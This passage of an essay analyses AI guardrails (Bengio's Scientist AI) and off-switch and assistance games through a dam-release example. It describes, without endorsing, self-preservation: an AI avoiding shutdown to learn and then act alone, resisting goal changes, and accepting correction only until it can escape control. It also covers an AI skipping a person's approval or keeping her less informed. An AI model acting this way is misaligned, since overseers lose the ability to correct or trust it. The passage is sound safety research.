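The averaging rule can be stricter than the worst-case rule. If the silt theory had weight 0.18, the average would be 0.116 and a guardrail using that rule would refuse the release. The worst-case rule with α = 0.2 would still leave the silt theory out of its cautious set and allow the release. Bengio and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a toy gambling experiment, in which a guardrail with α close to 1 rarely rejected anything. Designers can also make the averaging rule stricter by lowering its limit. A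 theory's weight times its harm probability is never more than the average, so if the average is at most 0.01, no theory with weight 0.1 or more can give a harm probability above 0.1.

Averaging is also easier in practice. There are far too many theories to list, but engineers can train a neural network to estimate the average directly. The harm bound requires searching for a pessimistic but credible theory each time the agent proposes something, and Bengio and colleagues expect the cautious set to be much harder to approximate than the weights alone.

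The cautious set has a clear advantage over averaging when the data cannot separate two theories that disagree about whether an action is harmful. Suppose a gauge in the town records floods, and harm means water in the streets on one theory but a high gauge reading on the other. While the gauge works, every observation fits both theories equally well, so evidence never changes the ratio of their weights. Now the agent proposes an action that would disable the gauge and then flood the town. If the theory about the gauge reading has most of the weight, the average chance of harm may be low. But if α is small enough, both theories are in the cautious set, and the theory about water in the streets leads the agent to refuse. Bengio and colleagues conclude that an AI using the cautious set could avoid a first act of tampering, provided that the true theory counts tampering as harmful.

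### The 2025 guardrail

In the 2025 paper's guardrail, Scientist AI first lists the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, then estimates the probability that the proposed action would violate at least one of them. If this probability is above a limit, the guardrail rejects the action.

Suppose the rule at the dam forbids flooding the town. Most people would take this to mean the houses, but it might also cover the gardens on the riverbank. The chance that water reaches the houses is 0.069, as before, and the chance that it reaches the gardens is 0.2. Giving the houses-only reading a weight of 0.8 and the wider reading 0.2 produces an average of 0.8 × 0.069 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.095, which is below a limit of 0.1, so the release is allowed. The three-step guardrail instead uses the chance of violating at least one plausible reading. Any water that reaches the houses also reaches the gardens,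 so this chance is 0.2 and the guardrail rejects the release.

The rule is therefore pessimistic about what the words mean, but its probabilities still average over theories of the river. Silt alone would not make it refuse the release, since 0.069 is below the limit. Bengio and colleagues suggest a further margin for errors in the neural network. If the network's estimate of 0.069 could be off by 0.04, a guardrail with this margin would use 0.109 and refuse.

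The guardrail also has to reject some questions instead of answering them. A conditional probability is one probability divided by another, and both are zero if the condition is impossible. Any answer then fits the training objective equally well. An agent that asked how likely a flood would be if the river below the dam were both full and empty could get a meaningless number that happened to be low. Rounding errors can also make answers unreliable when the condition is extremely unlikely, so Bengio and colleagues propose rejecting questions whose conditions have a probability below a small threshold.

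After a rejection, the system might pass control to a simpler AI that stays within narrower limits, or refer the case to a person. Bengio and colleagues also require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so that the agent can't easily get around it. For the short term, they propose adapting existing language models as guardrails by training them to explain what could go wrong. They expect stronger guarantees from a system trained from scratch.

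### The 2026 guardrail

In the 2026 version, Bengio and colleagues apply the comparison between answering and abstaining to the predictor's own answers, because an honest answer can still help someone do harm.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance of success at 55%. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds the figure even though it may be accurate.

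The test uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 30% chance corresponds to odds of 0.43. Log-odds are the logarithm of this number. The guardrail calculates

rise = log-odds of harm if it answers − log-odds of harm if it abstains

and counts a negative result as zero. If the rise reaches a set threshold, the system abstains. (Bengio and colleagues call this threshold α as well, but it has nothing to do with the α of the cautious set.) If the chance of harm without the toxin answer were 1%, answering would multiply the odds by 42, a rise of 3.7. A threshold of 0.69, which corresponds to doubling the odds, would block the answer easily.

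In the dam example, the comparison includes the risk that the storm could flood the town even if the gates stay shut, which a fixed limit leaves out. The release has an average flood risk of 0.069 in every row of this table.

| Flood risk with the gates shut | Odds multiplied by | Rise | Decision at a threshold of 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74 | 4.3 | Refuse |
| 5% | 1.4 | 0.34 | Allow |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0 | Allow |

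When the storm is the greater danger, the guardrail allows the release, while a fixed limit of 0.05 would block it. However, Bengio and colleagues built the rule for settings in which abstaining is the cautious choice. They note that the threshold needs a separate analysis if abstaining carries its own risks, and that an agent needs a conservative default action. Keeping the gates shut may not be a conservative default here.

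Using odds also means that a fixed threshold permits much larger absolute increases in risk when the danger is already high. With a threshold of 0.69, the guardrail refuses an action that raises the chance of harm from one in a million to three in a million. It allows one that raises the chance from 30% to 45%, because the odds do not quite double.

The 2026 test uses the predictor's overall probability, which combines the theories by weight. At the dam, the silt theory would count for only its 10% share. The test does not include the worst-case bound from the 2024 paper, although designers can set a low threshold to allow for errors. Bengio and colleagues expect a dangerous interpretation of the safety rule to raise the estimated harm by itself, if the predictor gives that interpretation enough weight.

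The fixed limit and the comparison with abstention apply to one decision at a time, but small risks add up. If an agent took 25 actions, each with an independent 10% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful outcome would be about 93%. The 2026 paper therefore also limits the total extra risk over the whole period of use. The paper points out that a system can pass every individual check and still exceed this limit, so somebody has to verify that the particular system stays within it, or assume that it does. One option the paper mentions is to give the system a total risk budget and divide it among the decisions.

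### The missing benefit

None of these rules from Bengio and colleagues includes the benefit of the action. In the off-switch game, the release was worth +10 or −40 to the people of the valley, and the AI's choice depended on both numbers. The guardrail would make the same choice even if the release were worth +1,000. The 2026 rule does credit an action for reducing the chance of the specified harm, here a flood in the town, but not for saving a harvest or keeping the power station running.

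The guardrail also doesn't account for the size of the harm, because it defines harm as a yes-or-no event. Ten centimetres of water in one street counts the same as the loss of the whole town. Designers could define several kinds of harm and set stricter limits for the worst ones, but the guardrail would still count all harms of the same kind equally.

*AI Safety* (2026) describes the guardrail differently, as a layer that estimates likely benefits, harms and uncertainty before a consequential action. A system could do this, but it would need another rule for trading them off, which neither the 2024 bound nor the 2026 threshold supplies. Leaving benefits out prevents an agent from getting a dangerous action approved by exaggerating what it would achieve, and gives the predictor one fewer quantity to get right.

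Benefits can still affect what the agent proposes. After the guardrail refuses the full release, the agent might look for the most useful release that would pass. Suppose letting out half the water has a 5% chance of flooding the town under the silt theory and almost no chance under the clear-channel theory. With α = 0.05 and a limit of 0.1, the guardrail allows it. It would also allow a release too small to help with the storm.

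## Whose judgement each design relies on

The guardrail refuses the full release no matter who is on duty at the dam. An AI in an assistance game sends the engineer its proposal only if it expects her decision to be good enough, so a careless engineer may never see the plan. Under Theorem 1, asking never lowers the expected payoff when the person always makes the better choice and knows everything the AI knows, but real engineers do neither. Their mistakes also affect the guardrail, but mostly before anyone proposes a release.

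### A toddler with an off switch

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch. The car is nearly sure what it should do, and a toddler could hardly understand a problem with its driving or respond sensibly. Because the argument depends on the child's limited reasoning, it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

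Their Theorem 2 combines the AI's uncertainty and the person's judgement in one formula. It assumes that the AI's beliefs about U, the value of the action, follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation):

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Δ is again the AI's gain from waiting, and π(U) is the person's chance of approving an action worth U. The slope π′ is how fast that chance rises as U increases. The average slope is positive for a person who tends to approve better actions, and zero for lightning. Because this average is multiplied by the variance, good judgement is worth more to an AI that is less sure.

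C is a correction, in which the person overrules the AI's best guess. A correction is a refusal when μ is positive, because the best guess is then to act, and an approval when μ is negative, because the best guess is then to stay off. The second term is the loss that corrections would cause on average if they came at random.

In the car, σ² is small and the slope is close to zero, so the first term almost vanishes. The second term is large, because the trip is clearly worthwhile and a toddler may well press a big red off switch. Δ is therefore negative, and since μ is positive, the car drives on without offering the switch. If a person is more likely to approve worse actions, the slope is negative, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is then never the best move.

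They model human error with a "noisily rational" person, who seldom gets important decisions wrong but often gets trivial ones wrong:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

When β is close to 0 she is rational, and as β grows her decisions approach a coin toss. The value of the release at the dam has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 15. A bell curve with the same mean and spread produces these results:

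| β | Chance that she approves a release worth −20 | σ² E[π′] | \|μ\| Pr(C) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.66 | 1.85 | 3.81 |
| 10 | 12% | 3.87 | 2.06 | 1.81 |
| 30 | 34% | 1.76 | 2.30 | −0.54 |

With β at 30, the AI opens the gates without asking. The engineer still approves good releases more often than bad ones, so her judgement has some value, but the AI expects to lose more from the good releases she would stop than it would save from the bad ones.

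### How many mistakes deference survives

Wängberg and colleagues consider the bell curve and the noisy-choice formula unrealistic in many cases. In their version, the AI can have any beliefs about U, and the person picks the better option with some probability and the worse one otherwise. Someone who picks the worse option behaves exactly like a rational person with the opposite preferences, so the AI may be facing either a partner or an opponent and doesn't know which.

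Its best move then depends on only five numbers. These are the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the person's chance of judging correctly in each of those two cases. (In the printed theorem, the last term has the chance of a correct judgement where it should have the chance of a wrong one. The proof has it right.)

Suppose the engineer at the dam chooses wrongly with probability ε, whether the release is good or bad. A good release then goes ahead with probability 1 − ε, and a bad one with probability ε:

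value of waiting = 0.9 × (1 − ε) × 10 + 0.1 × ε × (−40) = 9 − 13ε

Acting alone is worth 5, so the AI waits as long as ε is below 4/13, or about 31%. That allows for a lot of error, but refusing good releases lowers the value of waiting more than approving bad ones does. If the engineer refuses a fraction x of good releases and approves a fraction y of bad ones, waiting is worth 9 − 9x − 4y. An engineer who never approves a bad release but refuses 45% of the good ones makes waiting worth 4.95, so the AI stops asking her. One who approves every good release and 90% of the bad ones makes it worth 5.4, so the AI keeps asking, even though she stops only one bad release in ten. The AI's willingness to ask is therefore a poor guide to how well the valley is protected.

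ε here is the AI's estimate of the engineer's error rate. Wängberg and colleagues point out that an AI whose whole purpose is to benefit a person will still take a decision away from her if it thinks she is too irrational to know what benefits her. They mention inconsistent preferences as one source of error, and decisions that come too fast for people, such as trades made within milliseconds, as another.

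The simple cut-off at 31% may not carry over to several AIs acting together. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, studied two AIs that could each take one of two actions or let a fallible person choose. In one set-up, the AIs were unsure whether each had a best action regardless of what the other did, or whether it depended on the other's action, as in rock-paper-scissors. Over part of the range, an AI chose supervision more often as the person became less rational. Dable-Heath and colleagues call this counterintuitive and note that such effects are hard to predict.

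### A rational person who knows less than the AI

Even an engineer who never makes a mistake can't act on gauge readings that only the AI has seen. Garber and colleagues study a partially observable version of the game, in which each side sees only part of the situation. They prove that the AI may do better by not waiting for the person, even if that person is perfectly rational.

In one of their examples, a person wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and the AI has obtained a piece of code that works on only one of them. Legacy code works on 1.0 and modern code on 2.0. She knows the version, the AI knows the type of code, and all four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

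| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens to the files) | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks. On version 1.0, the person expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from running the code, so she refuses. On version 2.0, she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and approves. The average payoff is 1.

If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, she still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. The only case that changes is legacy code on version 1.0, which now runs and earns 3. This case occurs a quarter of the time, so the average rises to 1.75, the best the two can do. When the AI always asked, she had to refuse this harmless code because she could not tell it from code that would crash her computer.

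The AI could fix this by telling her which type of code it has. She could then run the code in exactly the two cases where it works, for an average of 2, and the AI could ask every time. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, an AI that can pass on everything it has observed loses nothing by always waiting. The same is true of an AI whose observations add nothing to what the person already knows, as in the original off-switch game. Conversely, if the AI knows everything the person knows, it never needs to ask.

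Between these extremes, informing the person better can make the AI ask her less often. Garber and colleagues show this with three versions of the operating system and two types of code. When the person can read only the first digit of the version number, the AI always asks. When she can read the whole number, it asks about one type of code and runs the other without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, because the AI and the person can now avoid the worst combination of version and code type and run the code in every other case.

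Giving the AI less information can have the same effect. In another example, a bug-fixing assistant can tell whether a program has few, some or many bugs, and it asks the programmer first unless there are many. If it can't tell some from many, it asks only when there are few.

Limited communication can also make the AI defer less than it would with no communication at all. In one family of games, the AI has three possible observations. If it can send no information, it always waits. With two possible messages, it waits with a probability that the game's designer can make arbitrarily small, and with three it always waits again. Better communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, but it can let the AI get that payoff by acting alone more often. This matters at a dam because the AI's sensor records are far too long for an engineer to read before the rain, so the AI can only send a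 summary, which holds limited information.

In these games, the person can learn from the AI's decision to wait. If she knows that the AI runs legacy code without asking, she can infer from a request for approval that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues also consider a person who ignores such clues, and they cite experiments in which people who could not coordinate beforehand reasoned in roughly this way. Giving this person more information can lower the average payoff, so the AI may have a reason to keep her less informed.

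The AI skips the question only when doing so raises the person's own payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that this still matters because the payoff function may leave out part of what she wants, and maximising it while avoiding shutdown can then be a bad trade. They leave open how often examples like theirs arise in practice, but their results show that an engineer's competence is not enough to make the AI defer to her. She also has to know, or be able to learn quickly, what the AI knows about the case.

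### Where people enter the refusal design

A guardrail decides whether to refuse without estimating the engineer's error rate. If she chose wrongly 40% of the time, an AI in the assistance game would open the gates without asking her, but the guardrail would refuse the release as before. Human mistakes can still affect the guardrail's decision through the limit and the evidence about what counts as harm.

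For their 2024 harm bound, Bengio and colleagues require a process that produces data about harm, rather than a formal safety rule written by developers. They leave the design of that process to future work. At the dam, somebody would have to record which past releases did harm, or describe harm in words and let the system learn what the words cover. Bengio and colleagues think labelling enough examples by hand is impractical, and suggest that the system should learn to turn written rules into events whose probability it can estimate.

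A mistake in the records can affect many later decisions. Suppose two theories have equal weight. Under one, harm means only water in the houses, and under the other it also includes water in the gardens by the river. Both predict that the dam's staff will log harm correctly 96% of the time. A release then floods only the gardens, and a clerk logs it as harmless. This entry had a probability of 0.96 under the houses-only theory and 0.04 under the gardens theory, so these become their new weights.

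If the clerk was wrong and the gardens do count, the true theory now has a weight of 0.04. A cautious set with α = 0.05 leaves it out, so the guardrail's later decisions will not take the gardens into account until better records restore the theory's weight. A wrong approval by the engineer affects only one release.

The limit is also a human choice. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues have the system allow or block an action according to "our risk tolerances". If the guardrail averages over theories, a limit of 0.1 allows the release and a limit of 0.05 blocks it. The farmers and the townspeople might well disagree about which limit to choose, since the farmers lose water and crops in an early release, while the townspeople could lose their homes.

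Better knowledge of the river would not settle this disagreement. In a gambling experiment by Bengio and colleagues, a machine has ten levers and explodes when a payout is too high. One of the guardrails they tested was given the true chance of an explosion for every lever. It prevented nearly all explosions over a run of up to 25 turns when its limit was low enough, but with a limit of 0.1 the machine still exploded often.

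### After a refusal

Somebody also has to decide what happens after the guardrail refuses. *AI Safety* describes a system that may allow an action, require more checks or a person's approval, or substitute a safer fallback. When a guardrail refers a case to a person, as the 2025 guardrail can, refusal only postpones human judgement.

The engineer who receives the refused release has no more information about the silt than the guardrail has. But she can consider the harvest and the storm, which a fixed limit on flood risk leaves out, and she can send a boat to measure the channel. She may also learn why the guardrail refused, because Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to summarise the reasons for its answers and explain any step in more detail on request. If the explanation shows that the refusal depends on the silt theory, she is better placed than the person in the file-deletion example,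 who had to guess the reason for a request.

How much protection remains depends on whether the engineer can overrule the refusal. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed releases are dangerous, and the guardrail refuses 8 of these along with 12 safe ones. The engineer has a one-in-four chance of approving any dangerous proposal she reads, and her mistakes are independent of the guardrail's.

| Arrangement | Proposals she reads | Dangerous releases that go ahead, on average |
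|---|---|---|
| She reads everything and there is no guardrail | 100 | 2.5 |
| The guardrail's refusals are final | 0 | 2 |
| She reads refused proposals and can overrule | 20 | 4 |
| Refusals are final and she reads what passes | 80 | 0.5 |

When she can overrule refusals, the 2 dangerous releases that the guardrail missed go ahead, and so do 2 of the 8 that it caught. This arrangement lets through the largest number of dangerous releases, even though it contains both protections, because a release needs approval from only the guardrail or her. The last arrangement requires both approvals. It is much safer, but nobody can overrule the guardrail's refusal of 12 safe releases, and with a storm coming the town may need one of them.

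Reading 20 proposals instead of 100 might make her more careful. But the refused proposals are often those on which credible theories disagree, so she may get them wrong more often than she would in an ordinary week. Her record on routine releases would then make her look more reliable than she is on the cases the guardrail sends her.

### Judging in advance or case by case

The people who define harm and set the limit have time to consult the farmers and argue over drafts, while the engineer may have an hour before the rain arrives. Some of their questions are also easier, because they can decide how much risk of flooding the town is acceptable without knowing whether there is silt in the river. And since they aren't judging a particular release, the agent has less opportunity to sway them with a one-sided account of it.

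Nobody can foresee every case. Bengio and colleagues compare giving an AI safe instructions to drafting laws without loopholes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare it to writing employment contracts, which cannot specify the right behaviour in every situation. Both groups therefore reject the idea of writing complete instructions in advance. In an assistance game the AI fills the gaps by asking, whereas Scientist AI refuses when a plausible reading of the instructions forbids the action.

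*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves a limit on rules of this kind. Suppose an AI agent must never open a certain vault. Running the agent's program will eventually reveal any violation, but no procedure can certify every program that complies without also certifying some that do not. A rulebook that never certifies a dangerous program must therefore fail to certify some safe ones. If the check has a fixed computation budget, whether a program complies becomes decidable, but no checker is both always correct and fast.

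The paper's result concerns a perfect guarantee covering every possible program, which a dam does not need. The paper does not claim that finite rules are useless or that deployed agents will fail. But the result does mean that a cautious set of rules for programs in general will reject some safe ones, and people will want a way to reverse those refusals. An engineer who reads one proposal has an easier task, because she only has to be right about that proposal.

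Judging in advance also changes how mistakes are distributed. Suppose ten dangerous releases come up over the years and the engineer has an independent one-in-four chance of approving each. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. Now suppose a committee sets a limit once, with a one-in-four chance of setting it so high that all ten pass. On average, 2.5 dangerous releases go ahead either way, but the chance that any go ahead is 25% under the committee's limit. This favours deciding in advance, because nobody can undo a flood. People could also lower a bad limit after the first disaster.

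The comparison assumes that the committee sets limits as well as the engineer reads proposals. That is plausible in ordinary weeks, when keeping the gates shut is safe and the committee only has to decide how much risk to accept. It is less plausible when the reservoir is nearly full and a storm is coming, because the committee must also have considered the danger of refusing. If it has not, the decision goes back to the engineer, who has little time and does not know about the silt.

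## What happens as the AI learns

An AI that runs a dam for years will see hundreds of the engineer's decisions and take thousands of readings from the river. In an assistance game, the AI asks the engineer because she knows things about people's wishes that it doesn't, and with each answer it has less left to learn from her.

Once an AI has learned all it expects to learn from people, it gains nothing by listening to them. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the AI alignment research organisation MIRI, described it in the Arbital article *updated deference*.

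### Learning first and then acting alone

Yudkowsky imagines an AI that thinks any of three very different utility functions could be right and believes that people know which one is. It starts work on a plan and sees its programmers walking towards the off switch, which is evidence that the plan serves the wrong function. If people would achieve fairly good results by the right function without the AI, letting them switch it off looks better than continuing to act on a guess.

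But the AI may instead be able to avoid being switched off, study people until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that function itself. If it is better than people at getting results, this works better than leaving the matter to them.

This affects the AI's behaviour before it finishes learning, because it can predict what it will want later. Suppose the engineer plans to switch the AI off for good and decide on releases herself. She chooses wrongly 10% of the time, so the AI values her decisions at 9 − 13 × 0.1 = 7.7 per release. If it expects to know the valley's wishes fully by next season, it expects 9 per release from then on. Over 100 later releases, it would therefore expect to lose (9 − 7.7) × 100 = 130 by being off, while asking even a perfect engineer about one release gains it 4.

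Her plan to switch the AI off is also evidence, as Thorstad argued about shutdown requests. Yudkowsky answers that the AI can take this evidence into account like any other, and will then trust its own updated judgement.

Designers might try to make the AI believe that it cannot learn which function is right by watching people. It would then have no reason to defer to their decisions. If no observation could settle the question, the AI would act as if it were certain that the average of the possible functions was right.

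Yudkowsky thinks the AI would need the stranger belief that its own conclusions will be wrong however carefully it reasons. He compares this to the decision theory puzzle Death in Damascus. A traveller must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people very well, has told him that he will die in whichever city he chooses. Yudkowsky offers the comparison as a direction for research and has no design that uses it.

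### How quickly the reason to ask runs out

When the chance of a bad release falls from 10% to 1%, the AI gains less from asking a perfect engineer (0.4 instead of 4) and tolerates far fewer mistakes from an imperfect one. Acting alone is now worth 9.5, and waiting for an engineer who errs with probability ε is worth 9.9 − 10.3ε, so the AI asks only if ε is below about 4%, compared with 31% before.

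The result is similar when the AI's beliefs follow a bell curve. With a mean of 5 and a perfect engineer, the gain from deferring is 3.81 when the standard deviation is 15, 0.42 when it is 5, and 0.004 when it is 2.

The AI can reach this point after very few observations. Suppose the valley's wishes stay the same from one release to the next, the engineer errs 10% of the time, and the AI considers each release on its own. An approval is nine times as likely if the release is good as if it is bad, so each approval divides the odds of a bad release by nine.

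| Approvals so far | Chance that the release is worth −40 | Gain from asking a perfect engineer | Highest error rate at which the AI still asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 4 | 31% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.49 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 0.14% | 0.055 | 0.55% |
| 3 | 0.015% | 0.006 | 0.06% |

Her error rate of 10% is well below 31% but above 4.7%. After a single approval, the AI makes the next release without asking.

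A refusal has the opposite effect. It raises the chance of a bad release to 50% and the gain from asking a perfect engineer to 5. But on average, her first answer reduces that gain from 4 to 1.3. In general, learning can only shrink the gain on average. The gain is the difference between the value the AI places on a perfect engineer's decision and what it expects to achieve without her. Learning leaves the average of the first at its starting value of 9 and can only raise the average of the second.

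This usually serves the valley well. If people are glad to trade some of the harvest for safety, the AI ends up making releases on its own 99% of the time. If the farmers regard the loss as a disaster, there is about an 11% chance that the engineer's mistakes still lead the AI to make releases on its own. Each further release then leaves the valley 40 worse off, and the engineer cannot correct the AI by refusing because it no longer asks her. It would have to learn of its error in some other way, perhaps from the farmers' complaints.

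The AI also learns how reliable the engineer is, and it may underestimate her reliability. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone who has to choose between options she cannot compare will look imperfectly rational to the AI, because she may choose differently when she sees the same options again. The engineer might well find it hard to compare a lost harvest with a danger to homes. If she reverses herself on 18% of the plans she sees twice, an AI that attributes this to independent mistakes will estimate her error rate at 10%. With that estimate, the AI will stop asking her once the chance of a bad release has fallen to 1%.

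### Other sources of information

In the off-switch game, the AI can learn what people want only from the person at the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. If the AI had other sources, it might disable its switch, learn from them, and then decide whether to act.

Suppose the farmers' cooperative has surveyed its members about early releases, and the survey has a 5% chance of giving the wrong impression. Reading it and acting on the result is worth 9 − 13 × 0.05 = 8.35, while asking the engineer is worth 7.7. The AI prefers the survey because it is more accurate. If the engineer never made mistakes, asking her would be worth 9 and the survey would offer no advantage.

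The AI can read a survey without disabling its off switch. It has a reason to disable the switch only if it thinks somebody might stop it before it finishes learning or acts on the result. Stuart Russell makes a similar point in an exchange with Yudkowsky in the Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He argues that continuing to observe is an action like any other, so the AI can tell a person what it plans to do and let them decide. He sees no problem with observing if it is certain to be harmless, and thinks the AI has a reason to ask if it might do harm.

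With a storm coming, observing for another day is risky because the reservoir keeps filling. Russell's point then gives the AI a reason to ask the engineer whether it may wait, provided that it trusts her answer. If it thinks she would wrongly stop it one time in ten, it again has to compare her judgement with its own.

### Obedience over time

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies how a robot's obedience changes as it learns from the orders it receives. In the simulations, a person orders a robot to take one of ten actions, and the robot can obey or choose another. Each action has ten features. The person's preferences are weights on those features, and the robot does not know the weights. She is noisily rational (β = 2), so she tends to order better actions but does not always pick the best. The robot works out which weights would make her orders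 so far most probable, then takes the best action under those weights.

At first the robot obeys nearly every order. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only optimal orders. Its reward rises above an always-obedient robot's and eventually reaches the maximum. Milli and colleagues also prove that a robot acting on the average of its posterior never does worse, in expectation, than an obedient one, and that such a robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. The less rational she is, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but it takes longer to learn because her orders are weaker evidence of what she wants.

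How the robot estimates the weights affects whether it obeys the first order. A robot that picks the weights that best explain the orders will obey the first one as long as some set of preferences would make that order the best choice. A robot that also uses a prior, which is optimal in theory, may disobey even the first order. Misjudging how noisy the person's choices are doesn't change the simpler robot's actions, but it may change those of the robot with a prior.

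Milli and colleagues then gave the robot the wrong number of features. With extra, irrelevant features, it obeyed more than a robot with the correct model and eventually reached the highest possible reward. With features missing, it obeyed too little and could end up with less reward than if it had followed every order. At the dam, an AI that knew about floods and stored water but not about the fish downstream might treat every order meant to protect the fish as a human error.

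A partial remedy is for the robot to obey its first ten orders and check, for each one, whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to obey. A robot with an adequate model should pass this check almost every time. If the robot often fails, its model is probably missing a feature, so it keeps obeying. With this check, the robot did better when features were missing and no worse when none were.

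Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until then. Their robot can do less damage than the AI at the dam. Each round is independent, so the robot cannot gain anything later by deceiving the person or disabling a switch now. The simulations therefore measure how much reason a learning robot has to obey, but do not show what a capable one might do to avoid control.

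### Testing Russell's reply

Russell describes an AI that starts with a weak prior, which rules out very little, and whose beliefs converge gradually. While it can still learn more, it will act cautiously, ask permission and observe. He rejects the idea that it would end up certain of a terrible goal. It could become certain of something false only if its prior had given the truth a probability of zero. Even then, he argues, people would probably be far better off with the AI than without it, provided its prior included a function so close to the truth that maximising it gave them 99.9% of the utility they could have had.

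Yudkowsky replies that an AI stops looking for evidence when gathering more is no longer worthwhile, even if it is still uncertain. He adds that the AI can predict when it will reach that point. He also expects that any learning rule people now know how to write down would converge on something far from what they really value.

The dam example supports Russell on one point, because the gain from asking a perfect engineer equals the harm the AI expects her to prevent. The incentive to ask therefore shrinks only as the need for her shrinks. When the chance of a bad release is 1%, acting alone is worth 9.5, and asking an engineer who errs 10% of the time is worth 8.87. If the 1% is accurate, the valley is better off when the AI doesn't ask.

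A broad prior preserves some doubt, but it does less to encourage deference than Russell suggests. The result that Bengio and colleagues use for theories of the world holds for any exact Bayesian learner, including an AI learning about people. If the farmers would regard the loss as a disaster, and the AI initially gave this a 10% chance, the probability that its belief ever falls below 1% is at most 10%. But a 1% doubt is too small to make the AI ask an engineer who errs more than 4% of the time. After two approvals, asking even a perfect engineer is worth only 0.055, so the loss from a short delay could exceed the value of her answer.

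Neth adds that an AI may value learning and still not be certain that it will learn people's actual preferences. Such an AI has less to gain from asking to begin with.

Russell defines his 99.9% by results, which matters because a utility function can agree with the true one about nearly everything and still lead to a much worse outcome, as the robot with missing features shows. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two sides disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of people that nobody can correct. If it could, Yudkowsky's argument holds. He grants that an AI would be safe to leave in charge if its learning rule reliably arrived at what people value, but people still could not stop it.

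Other research shows how an AI might ask less often without becoming more dangerous. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) models an agent that, at each step, either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what she would do. The agent tries to maximise the product of its probabilities of avoiding catastrophe at each step. This is a demanding standard, since an agent that runs a one-in-a-thousand risk each day has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 days. The aim is for the agent to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as its mentor while asking at a rate that falls towards zero.

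*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that acts alone if its situation is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks for help. At the dam, it would handle an ordinary spring release by itself but consult the engineer after a landslide had changed the valley. The agent resumes asking whenever something new happens, however confident it has become. This is closer to what Russell hopes for than the off-switch game can provide, because in that game whether the AI asks depends only on its estimate of U. But the mentor helps only when asked and cannot veto the actions the agent takes alone. The agent's performance is also measured against hers, so a careless mentor sets a low standard.

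People can also be useful to an AI that already knows what they want, as when the engineer notices that a gate motor is failing. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, lists this as one reason an AI might value oversight, but he calls it "a wasting asset" because the AI will expect fewer useful corrections as it becomes more competent. He also notes that an agent could accept corrections while they help it and escape control later. The AI's good behaviour in its early years at the dam would then be weak evidence of how it will behave later.

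Clark adds that the off-switch result applies better to shutdown than to a change of goal. Suppose the dam's owners want the AI to give the townspeople's wishes more weight. The altered AI would make worse decisions by the current AI's standard. Yudkowsky makes the same argument about changing the rule by which an AI learns its goal. The AI has a reason to resist that change, just as it would if its goal were fixed.

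### The guardrail learns too

A guardrail's evidence comes from observing the river. Suppose depth readings lower the weight of the silt theory from 0.1 to 0.01. With α = 0.05, the cautious set drops the theory, the harm bound falls from 0.60 to 0.01, and the guardrail allows the release. With α = 0.009, the theory stays in the set, the bound remains 0.60, and the guardrail blocks the release.

If the prior for silt is 0.1, the theorem of Bengio and colleagues gives a 90% guarantee only when α is below 0.01, so the guarantee holds at α = 0.009 but not at 0.05.

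The earlier river sensor example shows how the weight might fall. Each deep reading divides the odds of silt by three. The limit on flood risk is still 0.1.

| Deep readings in a row | Weight of the silt theory | Average flood risk | α = 0.05 | α = 0.009 | Chance of this run if there is silt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.069 | Refuse | Refuse | – |
| 1 | 0.036 | 0.031 | Allow | Refuse | 20% |
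| 2 | 0.012 | 0.017 | Allow | Refuse | 4% |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.012 | Allow | Allow | 0.8% |

If there is silt, a guardrail with α = 0.05 has a one-in-five chance of dropping the true theory after the first reading. With α = 0.009, dropping it takes at least three misleading readings. A theory that has left the set can also return. After three deep readings, two shallow ones would raise its weight to 0.016, and the guardrail would refuse again.

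If the channel is clear, the AI will eventually get enough readings to stop refusing, as it should. Once only the true theory is left in the set, the bound equals the true probability of harm.

Both designs can cut off part of their own evidence. An AI that stops asking no longer receives the engineer's answers, so a mistaken belief about the farmers can lead it to keep opening the gates through many releases. A guardrail that blocks every large release still gets depth readings from the sensor, but it prevents the most informative test, which is seeing how the channel carries a large release. If the guardrail is mistaken about the channel, it keeps the gates shut.

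### An incentive and a margin

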